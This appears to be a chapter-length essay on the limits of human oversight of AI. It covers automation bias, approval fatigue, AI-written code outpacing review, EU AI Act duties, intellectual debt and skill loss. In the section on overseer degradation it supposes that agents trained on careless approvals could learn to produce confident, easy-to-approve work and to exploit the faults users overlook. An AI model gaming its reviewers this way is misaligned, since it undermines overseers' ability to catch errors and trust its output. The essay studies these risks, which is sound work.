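A reviewer without authority can only watch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that giving people responsibility for preventing harm but no power to prevent it creates an illusion of control. Lack of authority may weaken the other conditions too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than those who had one.

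Reviewers often have ordinary reasons not to check carefully. An engineer reviewing a billing change, for example, may also have to ship it by Friday. Making her accountable can help, since people check more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the AI system, agreeing with it is easier.

But oversight doesn't have to depend on one person. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital in which a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers watch for a decline in the system's accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer can demand that the developers retrain it. The developers may notice a pattern that no radiologist could see in a single scan. An organisation can have good oversight even if some reviewers are weak, as long as someone else can find their mistakes.

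### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how automation undermines these conditions is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Bainbridge argued from earlier research and did not run an experiment for the paper.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards people as unreliable and automates whatever he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes many hard ones. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

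Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer do this, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

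An operator who takes over a plant needs to know its current state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this and must act on minimal information.

Bainbridge cited research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Asking operators to write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

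Bainbridge's deepest objection is that even a fully alert operator who has to check the computer's decisions faces "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and with more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that those decisions are correct and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should be adequate for checking them.

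Better automation therefore makes the operator's position worse, because failures become rarer, which gives operators less practice, and the remaining failures are the ones the designers did not foresee. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

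Some of Bainbridge's argument applies only loosely to the billing change. A pilot has to decide while the aircraft is flying, but an engineer can usually take an afternoon to read code. She can also judge some outputs she couldn't produce herself, as a person can check a long division by multiplying. Bainbridge's points about attention and practice carry over best, because an engineer who approves a hundred good changes in a row faces much the same boredom as a plant operator.

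### Automation bias, complacency and approval fatigue

Automation bias, complacency and approval fatigue are different failures, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. A reviewer with automation bias follows the machine's suggestion even though the evidence in front of her contradicts it. A complacent reviewer no longer looks at the evidence. A reviewer with approval fatigue has had to respond to so many requests that she answers without considering them.

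Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students do a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. All the students also had gauges that they knew were completely reliable. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most followed the recommendation. Professional pilots have made similar errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites error rates of around 55% among pilots in flight simulators, in situations where they could have found the problem by checking.

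Language models may encourage this bias because their mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six cases that a chatbot had made up. The researchers treat overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A tired lawyer may distrust a chatbot and still submit its citations unchecked to save time. They also found that overreliance made up a fairly steady share of reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. This does not suggest that the problem suddenly worsened with chatbots, although reported incidents are a poor guide to how often people make such errors.

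The standard experiment on complacency is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. The 24 volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. Volunteers whose system stayed equally reliable throughout noticed only about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed about 82%. When volunteers had only the engines to watch, they noticed nearly all the missed faults. Complacency therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention between tasks, and it can be sensible as long as the machine works.

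Developers who supervise coding agents take comparable shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't measure how many errors they miss.

The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from a related problem in medicine. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software showed them reminders during appointments (*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, 2017). With each additional reminder in the same appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated, but the researchers found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a new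 reminder just because time passed. The study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to ignore some of the reminders.

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues report that users stop paying close attention to these requests, though they cite no experiment that measures how quickly this happens. Tired users click "approve" so they can continue working, just as tired clinicians dismissed reminders.

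### Why a better machine can hide a weaker reviewer

Suppose a company's AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults. The company then buys a better system, and only 0.2% of its outputs are faulty. The reviewer now rarely sees a fault, so they pay less attention and catch only 20% of the faults.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Older system | Better system |
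|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 10 | 2 |
| Faults the reviewer catches | 8 | 0.4 |
| Faults that slip through | 2 | 1.6 |

Customers are slightly better off, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing. Even without her, the better system would let through only 2 faults, the same number as the older system with an attentive reviewer. A company that looked only at these results could reasonably stop reviewing.

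The fall from 80% to 20% is invented for the example and is steeper than experiments usually find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The change is in the same direction as in the example, though, and the participants had been searching for only a short time.

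The reviewer's loss of attention matters if the machine's errors later change. Suppose a new tax law takes effect and the AI system misapplies it, so that 10 of the next 1,000 outputs are faulty. The attentive reviewer would have let 2 through, but the inattentive one lets through 8. She may miss even more if she has learned to look for old faults, such as wrong addresses, rather than errors in tax calculations. A system update, or an attacker who has learned to mislead the system, could also change the errors in this way.

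The company is unlikely to get any warning. If faults occur at random, a reviewer who still catches 80% of them would find none in about one in five batches from the better system, because there are so few to find. A reviewer who catches 20% would find none in about two out of three. A month in which the reviewer finds no faults is therefore weak evidence of which reviewer the company has. The company could tell them apart by secretly planting 20 faults, of which the good reviewer would catch about 16 and the poor one about 4.

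### More code than people can review

A machine that produces more output can weaken review even if its error rate stays the same. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues traditionally review before anyone merges it.

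He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, active developers submitted 2.09 times as many per month as in early 2025, and the number merged per engineer was 2.31 times as high. The company labelled about 90% of the pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

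Applied to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote nothing | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers kept up their effort. Together they commented on more pull requests than before, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Some reviewers who approved without comment may have read the changes carefully and found nothing wrong.

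Quality did not visibly suffer, and two measures give good evidence against a sudden collapse. If poor code were slipping through, one might expect more pull requests that undo earlier ones, but their share (the revert rate) stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

It is much weaker evidence that review no longer matters. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the revert rate excludes faults that nobody has found, such as a security hole or a design that will be hard to change next year. Developers can also fix a fault without reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. The company was also unusually favourable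 to AI and set no limits on what developers could spend on it.

A similar pattern appears in open-source AI projects, whose code anyone can inspect. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, and human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use and to 46% on others. Reviewers may be spreading the same attention over more code, since writing the same number of comments on about 2.8 times as much code would reduce comments per line to about 35% of the earlier rate.

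Other studies of open-source projects are more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. These findings can both be true if a few difficult changes get long discussions and most get none. He et al. also found that AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers do not seem to scrutinize AI code less than other code.

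The largest AI laboratories may have gone further. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Outsiders cannot check how the companies count. The figures also do not show whether people read the code, but some employees say they seldom do. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

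### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up these problems in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that testing an agent beforehand and reading its final output are not enough, because it can take many steps that nobody planned, some of which cannot be undone. The user therefore has to follow its plans and actions as they happen, usually while trying to do her own work. There is too much to follow, so she relies on quick judgements. Over time she loses both the habit of close scrutiny and the skill it requires, which makes her a worse overseer of the next task.

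The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. It includes the small essay-writing study of brain activity, which other researchers have criticised severely. People also seem to lose skills because they stop doing a task, and overseeing a task doesn't always mean they have stopped doing it. A developer who reads an AI agent's code closely and asks why it works may learn from it, as customer support workers did from suggested replies. The claim is more convincing for people who mostly click "approve".

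Their more original point is that weak oversight could make the machine itself worse. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users accept their work. If a tired user approves whatever sounds confident, training on her approvals rewards confident summaries and simplified plans. These are easier to approve without thinking, so users scrutinize the next round even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer means someone checked. An agent might also learn which faults users overlook, which would be harder to detect than a general decline in quality.

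Researchers have found evidence for parts of this loop, such as people's preference for chatbots that agree with them. Mitchell and colleagues describe the whole loop as potential and do not show it operating in a deployed system. Developers could break it by having alert experts check a random sample of the approvals before training on them.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired user may not read an explanation, that a wrong explanation can mislead her, and that no interface can fix a workload that is too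 large.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on the ratings of careless users would not bring it about. This is a fair reply for present systems. But the worked example gives the objection some support, because it shows that a machine can become so accurate that its reviewer adds almost nothing on ordinary cases. The case for keeping her then depends on whether she would catch the unusual ones.

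### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some remedies make it harder to accept the machine's answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI system about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, though still too often. They tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a company that lets its users choose may end up with a less effective design.

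Some evidence also suggests that practising without the tool helps. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiment, but handed the engine task back to some volunteers for ten minutes (*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, 1996). After the automatic system resumed, these volunteers caught more of its failures than those who had never taken over. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the exercise probably restored their attention. Bainbridge had suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they couldn't. In 2013, US regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, according to Social Europe.

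The evidence for rotating reviewers is more indirect. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in attention. This supports short shifts for dull monitoring, but reviewing code is more varied than watching a dial. Rotation also gives reviews to engineers who are new to a system and know less about it.

People also check more if they have seen the machine fail. In an experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had seen a decision aid fail during training later verified more of its advice (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008). Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers still catch them. They warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff, and that reviewers might learn to look only for planted errors.

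Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test understanding directly. Independent auditors would select a piece of research or code at an AI laboratory and question the people responsible for it, who would not be allowed to use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of the laboratory's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No laboratory has tried this yet.

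Most of these experiments lasted less than a day, and their participants had less at stake than working professionals. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that research on how people work with AI typically consists of short laboratory studies. Such studies make it plausible that friction and practice improve checking, but they don't show that the improvement lasts through months of routine work.

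### What the law asks of human overseers

European law already relies on human reviewers. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and policing, but the AI-written billing change would probably fall outside the rule. The overseers must be in a position to:

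- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

For certain systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

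In June 2026, EU legislators postponed these duties. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

The Act covers most of what a reviewer needs, and it is unusual in mentioning a psychological problem, automation bias. But a reviewer can know about this bias and still be affected by it. The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch or how much time she must have for each decision. A provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button, and an employer could then give the reviewer 400 cases a day. The Act leaves it to standards, regulators and courts to settle whether that would count as effective oversight.

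In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. A government that could not justify letting an algorithm decide who receives a benefit may adopt the algorithm anyway if an official signs each decision. When the algorithm then makes a mistake, the public can blame the official instead of the people who bought or built it.

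Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but cite studies in which people did find machines' errors. In one promising design, the machine offers a short list that very probably contains the right answer, and a person chooses from it only when it has more than one entry. This made decisions more accurate on some tasks. Green's criticism is therefore sound as a warning against assuming that people will oversee machines well, but too sweeping if it means that they never can.

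Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan. A benefits office, for instance, might have to plant errors in a trial run and publish how many its officials caught.

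## Intellectual debt and dependence that is hard to reverse

If officials at a benefits office miss most of the errors planted to test them, the office ought to switch its algorithm off, at least for a while. It can do that only if the officials can still assess claims without the algorithm. Organisations can gradually lose this option by using answers that nobody can explain and by no longer practising their old methods.

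### From technical debt to intellectual debt

The idea that missing understanding is a kind of debt comes from programming. According to *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the American programmer Ward Cunningham wrote a report in March 1992 for a boss who knew more about finance than software. Cunningham compared shipping a first version of a program to borrowing money. The team gets something sooner, but every later change takes longer than it should until the team reorganises the program. The extra time is the interest, and reorganising the program repays the loan.

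In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham says he used "debt" to mean what his team had learned about its financial software but had not yet put back into the program. Many programmers now use "technical debt" for any careless code, but he objects that he never favoured writing code poorly. He warns that if programmers only ever add features, the program eventually contains no understanding at all, and the team makes no progress because all its effort goes on interest.

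In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) extended the metaphor to knowledge in general. He argued that people take on intellectual debt when they accept answers that work without trying to find out why. Medicine has many such debts. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism. Aspirin dates from 1897, but its main mechanism was not found until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. Zittrain puts the explanation later, in 1995, but even by 1971 people had been taking aspirin for over 70 years without knowing why it helped.

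People were right to take aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked, since someone with a headache mainly needs to know that the pill works and is reasonably safe. Zittrain agrees that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. The explanation was still useful, because it showed why aspirin irritates the stomach and helped chemists look for better painkillers.

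Zittrain worries that machine learning extends this way of making discoveries to almost every subject. A system finds patterns that predict the right answer but usually offers no theory of why they hold, so its users can't tell when it will fail. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image-recognition system labeled it guacamole with full confidence. A theory also gives people some warning, because they notice when it stops fitting the facts and look for a better one.

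With intellectual debts of this kind, the missing explanation may also be harder to find than aspirin's was. Private companies hold much of the data and can be satisfied with answers that sell, while the academics who most want to explain those answers may not know they exist. Some patterns may have no short explanation, in which case the word "debt" is misleading, because it implies that one can eventually be found.

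### Many unexplained systems at once

A single unexplained system can be worth using because people can test it and watch what it does. Zittrain worries more that many such systems will act on one another's outputs. His best example, which involves no AI, is from 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest copy of an ordinary used book about flies cost over $1.7 million on Amazon. One seller set its price at 99.83% of its rival's to undercut it slightly. The rival charged 127.059% of the first seller's price, probably because it had no copy and planned to buy one from the first seller if anyone ordered. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059). With one round a day, a $50 book would pass $1 million in 42 days.

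The sellers' rules were simple, which shows that interacting systems can cause trouble even when people understand how each one works. But Eisen could diagnose this case with a little arithmetic because the rules were simple. If a machine-learning system had set each price, he would have seen the prices rise but could not have said why, or which seller had to change what.

Testing all the combinations soon becomes impractical. Zittrain compares the problem to drugs that interact badly in the body. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Most of those combinations never occur in a real patient, and doctors who know how the drugs work can rule out many others. Without that knowledge, doctors discover bad interactions mostly when patients fall ill.

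Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" rather than a ban on unexplained answers. It would record where people use such answers, so that researchers can look for explanations where a failure would do the most harm. An AI system that invents pizza toppings can remain unexplained, but one that recommends medical treatment should be a high priority. For systems in wide public use, companies might have to deposit copies of their data and algorithms with an independent body.

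### When an essay no longer shows what its author knows

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, points out that intellectual debt used to require a deliberate decision. A hospital or a bank had to buy a system, integrate it into existing work and choose what to ask it. Now anyone with a chatbot can take on this debt in any task that involves writing. He asks what happens to a culture when a student's essay or an analyst's report no longer implies that its author understands the subject.

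Suppose that 50 of a teacher's 100 students understand a topic. Before chatbots, 45 of those 50 could write a good essay on it, and so could 5 of the other 50. The teacher could then be 90% sure that the author of a good essay understood the topic. With chatbots, good essays come from 48 of the students who understand the topic and 45 of those who don't. The teacher can now be only 52% sure that the author of a good essay understands the topic, barely more than the 50% chance for any student in the class.

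This makes intellectual debt harder to see. Patients can read in the modafinil leaflet that the drug's mechanism is unknown, but an AI-written report looks the same whether or not the analyst who signed it could defend it. Someone would have to question the analyst before entering the report on Zittrain's balance sheet. Even the analyst may not know whether they could defend it. O'Sullivan argues that writing is partly how people discover gaps in their own knowledge, so someone who skips the writing may never notice them.

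Essays were never perfect evidence of understanding, since students could buy them or memorise a textbook. Teachers can hold oral exams, just as LLVM's maintainers question contributors about AI-generated code. But giving 300 students a ten-minute exam each takes 50 hours, and few managers would question every analyst about every report.

### Dependence, reliance and irreversibility

A person relies on a system when they act as though its outputs were right. Their dependence on it is greater the more they would lose without it and the longer they would need to arrange to do without it. Dependence becomes irreversible only when people could not end it, whatever they were willing to sacrifice.

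A driver who follows a navigation app at every turn relies on it completely. If the app fails, she can follow road signs or ask for directions, and she arrives late. She therefore hardly depends on it, even if her sense of direction has weakened. A delivery firm that plans 5,000 stops a day with the same app depends on it more, because without the app the firm would miss deliveries until it had trained new planners.

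Hospitals depend heavily on their computers. In May 2021, criminals disabled the systems of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service needed about four months to restore everything. The hospitals could work without computers, but with more harm to patients than anyone would accept for long. They could return to paper permanently if they hired enough clerks, so their dependence is serious but reversible.

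Electricity is a more extreme case. A city without it soon loses its water pumps, phones and payment systems, and people would need decades to reorganise their lives to do without it. People may depend much less on the software that controls the grid. When hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, technicians went to the substations and restored power within about six hours by closing the switches by hand. A company that had dismissed those technicians might have needed far longer.

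Debt and dependence can occur separately. Aspirin's early users had a large intellectual debt but could easily have stopped taking it. A modern city depends on its grid, but engineers understand the grid well and can usually repair it. Zittrain fears the combination, in which people can neither explain a system's answers nor manage without them. He expects success to cause it, since people have little reason to keep an alternative to a machine that is always right. E. M. Forster imagined a possible outcome in his story about a society that cannot repair the machine that keeps it alive.

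### A model of skill under partial automation

How much people depend on a system varies with how much of their own skill they keep. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how this might change as a machine takes over more of the work. Let *S* be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery), and let *p* be the share of the work she still does by hand. Then

dS/dt = a·p·(1 − S) − d·S

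The first term is what she gains by practice. It is larger when she does more by hand and when she still has more to learn, and *a* is her learning rate. The second term is what she forgets, at the decay rate *d*. Her skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at S = ap/(ap + d). With *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1 per year, her skill in the long run would be:

| Share of work done by hand (*p*) | Long-run skill (*S*) |
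|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 |

A company that automates half of an engineer's work would hardly notice any loss of understanding. Most of the loss comes later, as the share of work done by hand falls from half to almost nothing.

The loss is also slow. An engineer with a skill level of 0.83 who suddenly starts doing only 5% of her work by hand would still be at 0.76 after one year and 0.54 after five. If she later fell to 0.20 and went back to doing everything by hand, she would reach 0.49 in one year and 0.73 in three. In this model, one person's deskilling is reversible and recovery is faster than the loss, but it is still too slow to help a company whose AI system suddenly fails.

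The model leaves out a good deal. It counts all practice equally, although an engineer who does only the hardest 5% of the work by hand may keep more skill than one who does only the easiest 5%. It also ignores that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and that they can learn something from watching a good machine. The model keeps *p* fixed, but someone who has become worse at a task may hand over more of it, which would speed up her decline and might produce the sudden collapse that Lin and colleagues predict. Finally, the learning rate depends partly on having experienced colleagues to learn from, so it may fall as they retire.

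### Losing a skill between generations

An anthropological model describes how a whole society might lose a skill in this way. Henrich (2004) developed it in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items when Europeans arrived. People on the Australian mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians' ancestors had walked to Tasmania from the mainland before rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onwards.

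Henrich's explanation has nothing to do with intelligence. He assumes that every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most learners do worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A large group is more likely to include such a lucky learner. In a small group, even the best learner may fall short of the old master, so the skill declines a little each generation. The average change in skill per generation is

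Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill grows only if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill that is harder to copy has a higher ratio of α to β and needs more learners. *Model 9*, an online tutorial that reproduces Henrich's results in code, compares a ratio of 7 with a ratio of 9 and imagines that the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000. With β set to 1, the formula gives:

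| Skill | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 | Change per generation with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler (α/β = 7) | about 616 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Harder (α/β = 9) | about 4,550 | +0.1 | −1.5 |

The smaller group keeps improving at the simpler skill while losing the harder one. Henrich thinks this fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared. He estimates that the island had about 800 to 1,000 learners for any one craft.

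Critics reject both Henrich's assumptions and his history. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point to studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or copies whatever is most common, population size makes no difference to skill. Henrich had shown that his threshold stays the same if learners copy their parents only some of the time, but this does not cover the case in which they always do. Vaesen and colleagues add that a shrinking group can practise more to make up for the loss of gifted learners.

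Other objections concern the mathematics. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses the suspicion that the result depends on Henrich's assumption about how skill varies, which makes exceptional successes fairly common. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less under another common definition of complexity.

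The Tasmanian record is open to dispute. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a review found that the bone tools Tasmanians lost were simple, and that Tasmanians made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes after the island became isolated. The same paper describes an experiment in which paper plane designs improved over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when each could learn from two or four, perhaps because people had too much to remember. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions small populations that kept highly complex technologies. By contrast, *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* uses rock art sites from around the world to link lasting innovations to denser populations.

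Tasmania is therefore a poor precedent for a modern loss of skill. It is still plausible, as in the model, that a hard-to-copy skill can decline even when every learner has a good teacher and tries to learn.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

A learner with an imperfect teacher may not be able to recover everything from the original written instructions, because some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully write it down. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an example. For "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers at American laboratories. The designers had detailed documents and powerful computer programs, but said they also needed judgement because the programs only approximated a real explosion. New designers acquired this judgement by working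 with experienced ones and seeing how test results differed from predictions.

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work also stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. They thought people could invent them again, but not simply by reading the files. They cited earlier weapons programmes as evidence. British scientists had worked on the first American bomb, which took about three years, yet Britain then needed almost six years to build its own. Britain also had less money and had to produce its own plutonium, which weakens this evidence.

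A later case supports their argument more directly. In the 2000s, the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a secret material used in its old warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had made the material had left. The new batches failed at first, and engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not recognised. The problem delayed the programme by about a year and cost nearly $70 million. The loss was not permanent because a rich government could afford to reverse it.

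Software contains similar gaps. Zittrain notes that banks still process trillions of dollars with programs written in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. COBOL textbooks are still available, but they won't explain why one bank's program treats a certain kind of account differently.

### Fewer junior posts

Companies could cause such a loss without intending to. Junior engineers traditionally learn by doing simple tasks that a senior engineer corrects, and AI systems are often good at these tasks. A company that gives the tasks to an AI system saves a salary now and still has its senior engineers to check the work. It also has little reason to train juniors for the good of the profession, since a rival may hire them as soon as they are useful.

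The consequences would take years to appear. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 juniors a year, each becomes senior after ten years, and each then works for another twenty, so the profession has 20,000 seniors. If it starts hiring only 500 juniors a year, the number of seniors will stay at 20,000 for ten years and then fall by 500 a year. If employers notice the decline in year 12 and immediately hire 1,000 juniors a year again, the number will keep falling until year 22, when it reaches 14,000. It will not return to 20,000 until year 42, though the profession may need fewer seniors by then.

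Under Henrich's model, the remaining juniors would also find it harder to match the best of their predecessors. This could matter for knowledge that only a few people share, such as why the billing company's software works as it does, though it matters little for common skills, because millions of people around the world program and learn from one another. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument also applies to the knowledge that few people share, since the company's documents will not contain everything its senior engineers know.

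It is unclear whether AI has already reduced the number of junior jobs. The most widely cited evidence that it has comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from a large American payroll company. By mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs was stable or still growing, as one would expect if AI mainly replaced beginners.

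But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing unusually fast. These findings could all be correct, since a decline among young workers in a few occupations may not show up in broader measures. None of the studies measured how well the remaining juniors were learning their jobs.

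### How cheaply could people relearn?

Optimists can answer that relearning is easier than it used to be. Unlike prehistoric toolmakers, who left no written instructions, programmers leave every past version of their code and often their discussions of it. AI tutors can help people study this material, and one already outperformed a good physics class at Harvard. In Henrich's model, better teaching leads to more accurate copying. If it reduced the ratio of α to β from 9 to 7, the number of learners needed would fall from about 4,550 to 616. But a tutor can teach only what somebody recorded or what it can work out itself, so the Fogbank engineers would still have had to find their impurity by experiment. An outage could also disable the tutor just when people need it, although a company could keep a separate copy.

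Competition between AI companies offers another kind of protection. If one supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt, the billing company can switch to another, perhaps within days. The company then depends little on any one system but may still depend heavily on having some AI system. Switching would not help if all the available systems made the same mistake in applying a new tax law and nobody at the company could apply the law by hand.

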